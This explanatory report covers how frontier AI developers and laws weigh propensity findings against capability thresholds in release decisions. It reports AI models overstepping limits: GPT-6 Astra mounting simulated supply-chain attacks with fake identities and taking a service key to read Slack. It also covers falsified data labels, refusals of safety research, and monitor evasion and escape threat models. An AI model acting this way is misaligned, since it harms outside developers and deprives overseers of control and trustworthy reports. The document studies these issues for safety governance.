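# How propensity findings should enter AI release decisions built around capability thresholds

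## What are capability thresholds and propensity findings?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before releasing one, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test it for dangers. Each developer decides how to respond to the results largely by following its own frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its strongest models. These frameworks are based mainly on what a model could do, such as help a novice make a known pathogen or break into a well-defended network. The same round of testing also produces evidence about what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, but it is much less settled how that evidence should affect release decisions.

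OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, along with a document describing its tests and safeguards. That document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports both a capability threshold result and a propensity finding. On capability, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework and one that none of its earlier models had reached. Roughly, this means Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them with no person guiding the steps. The propensity finding came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, which gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra left the challenge and went after targets on the simulated internet. Its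 methods included offering malicious code to open-source projects, inventing fake identities to deceive the developers, and making honest contributions first to win their trust.

Which of the two should decide whether, and on what terms, the model goes out?

The second result calls for caution. When AISI reworded the task to rule out internet access more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 runs in 500. Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, sometimes correctly spotting inaccuracies, and AISI could not yet tell how much this suspicion explained the attacks. Published figures also differ. OpenAI's count implies that Astra attacked in 12% of runs, but *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a share more than twice as high. Comparisons with older models are mixed too. Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5,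 according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), but it respected restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's own tests.

GPT-6 Astra is not the only such case. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models yet in cybersecurity. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cyber tests. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, again reached Critical in cybersecurity and behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) review of its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

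### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. It is based on how that ability could lead to harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an area of ability only if, among other things, it can trace a plausible path from that ability to severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and can build tests that follow the ability closely. It then sets the threshold at the ability that would make that harm possible. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

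ExploitBench, one of OpenAI's cyber tests, measures whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into an attack. The model earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit for running code of its own choosing on the target. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that Astra had partly memorized old flaws, so it also built a version from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

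A capability threshold is described in words, so somebody has to judge whether a model's test scores meet it. In biology, for example, OpenAI sets "indicative" marks for its tests, often at the level of a strong human expert. Astra passed three of the four tests. It scored about 56% on a set of 322 virology questions, where the mark was 31%, but fell short on a test of fixing published laboratory protocols. OpenAI thought two of the tests might now be too easy to be informative, and decided to treat the model as High, the level below Critical, as a precaution.

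The judgment determines when OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. At High, it must have them before it deploys the model. At Critical, it must also have them during development, even if it does not plan to deploy the model. The 2025 text adds that OpenAI must halt development at Critical until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

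Uncertainty about a model's abilities can be enough to start this process. On August 7, 2026, four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical ability. It tightened its internal controls and paused work on Astra that did not yet comply with them.

### What a propensity test does differently

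Propensity is how likely a model is to act in a certain way when it has the ability and the opportunity. A propensity finding is a test result or an observed incident that bears on a model's tendency to deceive, sabotage, preserve itself or break restrictions. The distinction AI developers now draw between capability and propensity goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose 21 authors included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper proposed one family of tests for how capable a model is of causing extreme harm and another, called alignment evaluations, for its propensity to do so.

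AISI has run both capability and propensity tests on Astra, each time with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The tests differed in what AISI asked the model to do. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the capability test, in which the model was asked to break into a well-designed company network with no deliberately planted weakness. In the propensity test, AISI looked at whether Astra would attack outside projects without being asked to.

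A capability tester tries to get the model's best performance by giving it good tools, helpful prompts and several attempts. Even then, the result is only a lower bound, since somebody else may find a better prompt. Refusing is a propensity, and the tester deliberately removes its effect on the score. Astra refuses many questions about dangerous biology, which would lower its scores, so OpenAI also reports scores that count every refusal as a correct answer. On one set of 60 questions, this raises Astra's score from 63% to 90%. For the most sensitive tests, OpenAI also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model.

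A propensity test measures what a model does when the choice is left to it. The tester usually gives the model an ordinary task, adds a forbidden shortcut or a barrier, and counts what happens over many runs. After its models misbehaved during hacking exercises, OpenAI built such a test from very hard exercises, planting a second copy of the answer in a neighbouring system that the model was not supposed to attack. Getting that copy took about as much skill as one of the easier exercises. If it had been as hard as the task itself, a model that left the copy alone might simply have been unable to get it. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted systems in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

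Comparing that zero with AISI's 60 in 499 shows that a model may stay inside the rules in one setting and still break them in another where the rules are vaguer or the temptation is different. OpenAI attached the same warning to its own result. Capability findings have no close parallel, because a model that breaks into a hardened network even once has shown that it can.

Capabilities and propensities also relate differently to success on a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) treats propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behavior and expresses the difference using mathematics from exam statistics. For a capability, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is the sharpness of the transition between failing and succeeding, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.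 More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, θ is the level of the propensity, and the chance of success is high only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Apart from a scaling factor, that chance is σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless model takes the third and a timid one takes the first, even if both can calculate the averages. In experiments on six families of language models, the researchers predicted behavior better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. They measured mild propensities, such as risk aversion and a liking for red over blue, so the result supports the general point but is little evidence about sabotage. The band is still useful for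 thinking about safety, because a coding agent can ask permission too rarely to be safe or too often to be useful.

### Misuse and misalignment

A model's dangerous abilities can lead to harm through misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm, as when a criminal has it write an intrusion tool or a terrorist asks it for laboratory help. In misalignment, the model uses its abilities harmfully of its own accord, against the wishes of its developer and its user. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished both from incompetence, where a model fails at an important task because it lacks the ability to do it well.

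A model can be misaligned in this sense without having a secret plan. OpenAI traces most of the misalignment it sees in coding work to overeagerness combined with a habit of reading instructions too permissively. In one simulated task, the user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took the service's secret key from its settings and used it to read messages on Slack, the company's chat system, although nothing in the conversation permitted it to take the key.

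Misuse and misalignment call for different defenses. A developer can guard against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening requests and responses, and restricting who can use the most dangerous functions. It can guard against misalignment by training the model to behave better, confining it to a closed environment and monitoring what it does. Some defenses against misuse, such as checking customers' identities, do not help against misalignment.

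### Why developers built their frameworks on capability

The case for focusing on capability is clearest for misuse, because the user supplies the intent and the model needs no bad tendencies of its own. The model's good tendencies still matter, and Shevlane and colleagues include resistance to malicious users among the behaviors that alignment evaluations should check. But attackers can rephrase requests, retry and share techniques until the model complies, so a developer planning for them has good reason to ask what the model could do if it cooperated fully.

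A model's abilities also limit the harm it can do, whether a user directs it or it acts on its own leanings. A model that cannot write a working exploit cannot take down a hospital with one. People can use this argument without knowing anything about the model's character, and for some years it was the main reason for judging models safe. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' "own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas its framework tracks. The limit is looser than it looks, because a user or another AI system can supply a missing skill, and developers sometimes learn late what a model can do. Many months passed after the arrival of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it much better. Once a model crosses the threshold, the argument no longer gives a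 reason to think it is safe.

In 2023, capabilities were also easier to test than propensities. A capability test usually has an outcome that a machine or an expert can check, such as whether an exploit runs. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build, because the developer needs assurance that the model will behave well across a huge range of situations, most of which no tester will think of. A chatbot's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. A model that recognizes a test might also behave well only until the test ends. Capability testing has since turned out to be messier than it looked. Memorized answers, refusals and tests that have become too easy all make the Astra results harder to interpret.

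Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, "*assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". This rule assumes the worst about both the user's intent and the model's. They say that before deploying such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that the model will behave as intended. In the 2023 scheme, then, capability determines how dangerous a model is initially judged to be, and evidence about propensity is a condition of releasing it. The paper does not specify how strong that evidence has to be, or what a developer should do when it is mixed.

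### Release happens in stages

"Release" covers several decisions, each of which widens access to the model. During research use, a small group trains and tests it. In internal deployment, the developer's staff use it for everyday work, often as an agent that writes code inside the company's systems. External release gives customers access, sometimes starting with a small group. Shevlane and colleagues recommended widening exposure gradually as evidence of safety accumulates. They thought even internal use might require testing beforehand, since a coding assistant could insert subtle weaknesses into the code it writes.

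The risk of misuse grows mostly at the last of these steps, when strangers get access. Misalignment can do damage from the start, even without a release. In recent incidents that AISI cites, AI systems attacked real targets when their testers had asked them only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's framework reflects this difference. For a model at High in cybersecurity, it requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment and safeguards against misuse before external deployment.

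OpenAI made staff access to Astra depend on the model passing a set of alignment tests. It restricted the model's use at first, then opened it more widely inside the company as a coding agent. Outside the company, OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a group of testers, then to more people doing defensive work through an access program called Daybreak Blue.

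## What do company frameworks and laws say about propensity?

Company frameworks differ widely in how much evidence of good behavior they demand before a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve of them. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a model's abilities and access mostly determine when the developer has to act. The developer then uses propensity evidence to help argue that the model is safe enough. xAI instead set a maximum rate of lying.

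### Anthropic: one kind of evidence among four

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, the fifth version that year. Its central table lists thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow these industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

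An AI system meets the threshold in the misalignment row, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could, "if directed toward this goal", carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For now, Anthropic is mainly worried about models used inside AI companies, which might tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

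Because of the words "if directed toward this goal," a model's propensity does not affect whether it meets the threshold. A coding agent with no record of misbehavior meets it if the company's researchers depend on the agent enough, while a chatbot that lies constantly but has no tools and no access to anything important does not. The threshold is also unusual because a developer can bring a model back below it by removing permissions, which does not work for a threshold based on ability alone.

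Once a system meets the threshold, the right-hand column calls for a strong argument that it will not carry out such sabotage. While the risk is merely plausible, the argument can be simple and rest mostly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to combine some of the following:

- internal barriers, restrictions and code review that limit a model's opportunities for sabotage
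- capability tests showing that the model cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which generally means sabotage that nobody notices
- monitoring or restriction of what models do inside the company
- evidence that the model lacks the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users

Anthropic assigns no weights to these. Suppose a test shows that a model deceives its users in 3% of runs. The developer can no longer rely much on the last item, but it can still argue that the barriers and the monitoring would hold. That item is also worded too narrowly to cover the attacks in AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which targeted outside software developers rather than users of the model. Anthropic would presumably count such attacks anyway, since its own concern is sabotage of the company.

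Anthropic's own commitments, in the middle column, are mainly to report. It will issue regular Risk Reports describing its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. It expects to keep meeting the recommendation in the right column but doesn't guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

This arrangement replaced a stricter link between capability and propensity. Under the previous policy, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, roughly the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it liked. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised a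 few months earlier to do for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. In other words, the capability test had become too unclear for the company to use in deciding when to start arguing about propensity. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy made Risk Reports a standing requirement.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. For every model the report covers, Anthropic must give the results of alignment and capability tests, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify it. One of the main claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that the expected harm from *known* misalignment is low. A bad finding therefore feeds into an estimate of harm and is not judged against a pass mark.

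Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis in two situations, and propensity is mainly relevant to the second. The first is when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more *capable* than those already analyzed. A model of similar ability that behaves much worse does not trigger this requirement. The second is when a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater *risks* from misalignment or automated research. A bad propensity finding could meet this condition with no change in ability, and Anthropic would then have 30 days to publish.

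The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. These people can stop a release because of a bad finding, but the policy usually doesn't require them to. They can also stop for other reasons. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

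The policy does commit Anthropic to delays in two scenarios. Both involve models that it calls "highly capable", which means that they cross its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers it met if AI progress doubles in speed, or it expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause. (Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one. If the usual yearly gain is ninefold, the doubled gain is 81-fold.)

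In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

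At this level, a developer needs the same kinds of evidence about misalignment "but to a greater degree". Anthropic adds a warning that is not in the misalignment row. AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so the developer has to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence about themselves. A propensity result that shows no misalignment is weaker evidence if the model helped to produce it.

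On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company gave its uncertain judgment that this model had not met it. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true. But the policy defines "highly capable" model by model, so it is unclear to what extent the delay commitments now apply. Those commitments also depend on evidence about competitors, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough.

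### OpenAI: from safeguards to stage reviews

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not for deception or sabotage. It lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories, which means OpenAI studies them but has not set a level at which it must act.

OpenAI's framework considers propensity evidence when assessing a model's safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendation on one report about a model's capabilities and another about its safeguards. For safeguards against misalignment, OpenAI can argue that the model lacks the autonomy to do harm by itself, that it reliably follows human values or instructions and shows few signs of deception or scheming, or that oversight and the design of the surrounding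 system will stop harmful actions.

OpenAI's approach resembles Anthropic's, and a bad propensity finding has a similar effect. It weakens one argument without affecting the others. If a model often deceives people but stays below High capability in every tracked area, the framework's thresholds do not require OpenAI to have any safeguards against misalignment.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the urgency to an incident in which an OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. So both a model's conduct and a model's ability prompted the change. OpenAI considered the original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own,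 according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI kept using the 2025 thresholds during the rewrite and judged Astra by them. Meanwhile, it introduced a stricter rule for its research systems. Automated monitors check a model's reasoning and tool use, and OpenAI halts the process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, eWeek reported.

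Suspicious behavior is enough to trigger the 30-minute rule. Nobody has to show first that the model is dangerously capable, and the people who want to continue bear the burden of proof. But the rule stops only one process and does not determine whether OpenAI may later release the model.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for evidence as early as training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power,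 because complex new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Because they include these investigations, propensity findings can inform the decision to continue training, well before anyone discusses release. But OpenAI described the guidelines as initial and said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

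In November, OpenAI came closer to a rule with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which requires a model to pass a safety review before moving from one release stage to the next. The review assesses both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short of the required standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold release, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

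How much a propensity finding matters depends on the stage of development. During research, OpenAI does not trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models without internet access and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI has planned for a model trying to break out at this stage, although an attempt would still be a bad sign.

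When OpenAI deploys a model internally, the model leaves the sandbox and can reach the internet and the company's Slack, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Safety then depends less on containment and more on alignment, so OpenAI tests alignment and monitorability before internal deployment. In some tests, it looks for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. In others, it replays records of real work with Codex, its coding tool, to measure how the new model tends to behave in the same situations.

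Monitorability is how well overseers can detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning and actions. Overseers are more likely to catch a model that writes down its intention to cheat than one that cheats without leaving any sign. A model with a mediocre record on alignment might therefore be easier to manage than one that misbehaves less often but hides it well. OpenAI tests both alignment and monitorability, so it can take this into account, but it has not published a formula for weighing one against the other.

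Before external deployment, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety tests, and it adds outside testers for its most capable models. 日本時事新聞 explains that OpenAI also reviews the warnings its monitors raised while staff used the model, to see whether the model's underlying behavior has changed. These warnings provide evidence from ordinary work, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory test.

A sufficiently bad propensity finding can thus block a move to the next stage by itself, a change from the 2025 framework. But OpenAI has published no pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell from these rules whether 60 attacks in 499 simulated runs are too many.

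OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide rules that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding agreed capability levels. It wants the first check to be on monitorability, according to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal leaves open where the threshold should be and how a developer would pass the check.

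### Google DeepMind and xAI: opposite approaches

Google DeepMind treats misalignment mostly as a question of ability in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company looks for instrumental reasoning, which here means the ability to work out steps toward a goal, including steps that would undermine human control. It focuses on situational awareness, which is a model's ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment, and stealth, which is its ability to get around basic oversight.

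A model reaches Level 1 when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The proposed response is to monitor the model's written reasoning automatically. A model reaches Level 2 when the company cannot rule out that outcome even with this monitoring. The company was researching safeguards for Level 2 but had not settled on one, and it called the whole approach exploratory.

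A perfectly obedient model can reach both levels, while a model that tries to deceive its overseers and gets caught every time may reach neither. Google DeepMind has a clear reason for working this way, since people are likely to notice a model's bad tendencies if it is bad at hiding them. The drawback is that evidence of those tendencies does not trigger anything by itself. It matters when the company argues that a model with these skills is still safe.

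xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 had a numerical rule about behavior. To accept the risk of deploying a system, xAI required a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK, a benchmark that separates lying from being wrong. The tester first asks neutral questions to establish what the model believes. The tester then puts it under pressure to say something else, for example by having it speak for a company with something to hide. The model counts as dishonest if it contradicts its own belief. If it sincerely repeats a mistake, it does not.

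Under that rule, a bad propensity result was enough to block deployment, whatever the model's capabilities and without any judgment about residual risk. But the ceiling was very loose. A model that lied in 49% of test cases would have passed, and so would a model that never lied under pressure but sabotaged code. xAI said it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks.

### The laws: duties to assess and report

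The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It treats propensities as a source of risk separate from capabilities, and those it lists include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to deceive, resistance to changes in goals, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory has to assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

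Signatories must also define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and *may* add propensities. They may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, so a bad propensity finding can block a release if the developer gives it enough weight in its own assessment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. One kind of incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Most propensity findings in system cards come from such tests, so developers do not have to report them. Even when a finding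 qualifies, the law does not require the developer to withdraw the model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows what a company makes of these duties. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU code, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own, sometimes stricter, practices. It defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and divides the risk into three tiers:

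- **Tier 1:** The model completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives only in narrow situations where the prompt pushes it hard to do so.
- **Tier 2:** The model roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and is able to evade detection reliably, including by monitors that read its reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

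OpenAI defines its tiers almost entirely by ability. For example, Tier 2 includes a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so", even if it never does. The EU code allowed OpenAI to include propensities, but it mostly left them out. OpenAI does call the tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. Propensity can matter more in the next step, when OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

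OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for more legislation. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for California to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and the pace of frontier development. Amodei wrote that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong; at present, doing so is mostly voluntary.

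| Framework or law | What triggers action | Where propensity evidence enters | Can a bad finding alone block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (July 2026) | Reliance, access and ability together | One of four kinds of evidence against sabotage | Only if executives so decide; delay commitments cover two narrow scenarios |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High or Critical capability | Case for safeguards against misalignment | Not automatically |
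| OpenAI, stage reviews (November 2026) | A move to the next stage | Alignment and monitorability tests | Yes, but with no published pass mark |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Situational awareness and stealth | Argument that a model with these skills is safe | Not automatically |
| xAI (August 2025) | Planned deployment | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Yes, at 50% or more |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | The model's systemic risk | Risk assessment; optional in risk tiers | Only if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
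| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developer's size; serious incidents | Reports of deception against the developer | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Tiers based mainly on ability | Estimate of remaining risk | Only if it makes the remaining risk too high |

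## How is propensity measured, and how much do the results prove?

Nearly all of these rules let someone judge how much a propensity finding should count, and the answer depends on how testers obtained the finding. They have four main ways to learn what a model tends to do: put it in invented situations, have another model probe it, rerun real conversations with it, or monitor its work inside the developer's company. None of these methods can show that a model is safe in the way that a working exploit shows that it is dangerous.

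### Constructed scenarios

A tester who builds a scenario decides what misbehavior to look for, then writes a situation that gives the model an opportunity for it. In one of AISI's scenarios, the model is an assistant that picks out the Slack messages a chief executive most needs to see, and one of the messages recommends discontinuing the assistant. A second model, given a written description of the misbehavior, labels each run by whether the assistant withheld that message.

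This method can test situations that almost never come up in ordinary use, including ones that would be disastrous if they were real. But it can only find misbehavior that someone thought to test for, and the measured rate depends on the scenario as much as on the model. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, ran a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 cases expected at the earlier rate.

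A model may also refuse the task it is being tested on. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the safety work. A model that refuses the work has no chance to sabotage it, so those runs are little evidence of whether it would.

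The bigger problem is how testers write scenarios. Models rarely misbehave, so testers often have to keep rewriting a scenario until they get some misbehavior to study. Suppose a tester starts with a story in which the company plans to replace the model, sees no misbehavior, and adjusts the details until some appears. The tester then removes the threat of replacement, finds less misbehavior, and concludes that the model was trying to save itself. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the tester tuned the other details with the threat in place, and almost any change would probably have lowered the rate.

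Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) call this circular analysis in *Propensity Inference*. They faced the temptation themselves, because the first versions of their tests typically found no misbehavior. Their study partly responds to Summerfield and colleagues (2025), who criticized propensity research for relying on anecdotes and lacking clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at AISI, registered their plan in advance. They still had to rewrite their scenarios to get misbehavior, but they tried each change on randomly chosen models and conditions so that the rewriting would not favor the explanation they were testing.

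They then collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 language models in 11 scenarios, varying 12 features of the situation independently. Six of these environmental factors were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent working out how to get its way. Examples are a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goals and people's, and a hint that humans will review its actions. The other six included the calendar date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently or consult people. The researchers fitted the chance of misbehavior as

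P = σ(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the earlier formulas, b is a baseline for a given model in a given scenario, and each c is the push from one factor at its current setting. They express the size of a push as a change in odds. On that scale, going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 33% to 50%.

Strategic and non-strategic factors explained behavior about equally well, with no trend in either direction as capabilities improved. If models had misbehaved because they were scheming, that is, calculating how to get around the people in charge, one would expect strategic factors to dominate, and perhaps to matter more in stronger models. The most consistent change was that stronger models reacted more to goal conflicts, although models varied a lot. Explicit instructions not to misbehave were among the factors with the largest effects.

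AISI's attack simulations with Astra fit that last result. The clearer wording reduced attacks from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500, which cut the odds by a factor of about 34, though that factor is rough because the second group had only two attacks. A developer that reported results for only one of the two wordings would give a very misleading picture of the model, in one direction or the other.

*Propensity Inference* answers the complaint about controls fairly well, but it doesn't establish how often models misbehave in real use, and much of the misbehavior it studied was mild. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on whether each one measured what it was supposed to, covered all of it, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. None scored high on the last point. They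 call loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. The studies cover models only up to mid-2025. The reviewers add, in the experimenters' defense, that nobody could responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviors.

Researchers can also answer the charge of anecdote by checking whether small tests predict anything larger. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 29 short tests of their motives, abilities and skill at evading monitors. The combined scores correlated at 0.84 with the models' average failure rates in 400 longer test cases. This is encouraging, but with only 13 models the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.54 and 0.95, and for individual scenarios the measured correlation fell to 0.57. The longer cases were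 also simulations, so the study shows that some tests predict other tests, but not yet that they predict what happens in deployment.

### Auditing by another model

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, and a fixed script can't respond when the model does something unexpected. In an automated audit, one language model simulates the environment of the model under test, and another reads the transcripts afterwards. AISI ran its attack simulations of Astra this way, using an internal version of the auditing tool Petri. Astra had no access to a real network. Other language models made up the response to each of its commands, so the simulation could continue when Astra set out to win a software developer's trust under an invented identity.

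The transcripts are often more informative than the count. In runs chosen because they were more likely to provoke an attack, Astra considered the limits of the task in its written reasoning every time. It asked the user for permission to do certain things 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, including some it had identified as automated in its reasoning. Astra seems to have known about the limits but needed little justification to cross them.

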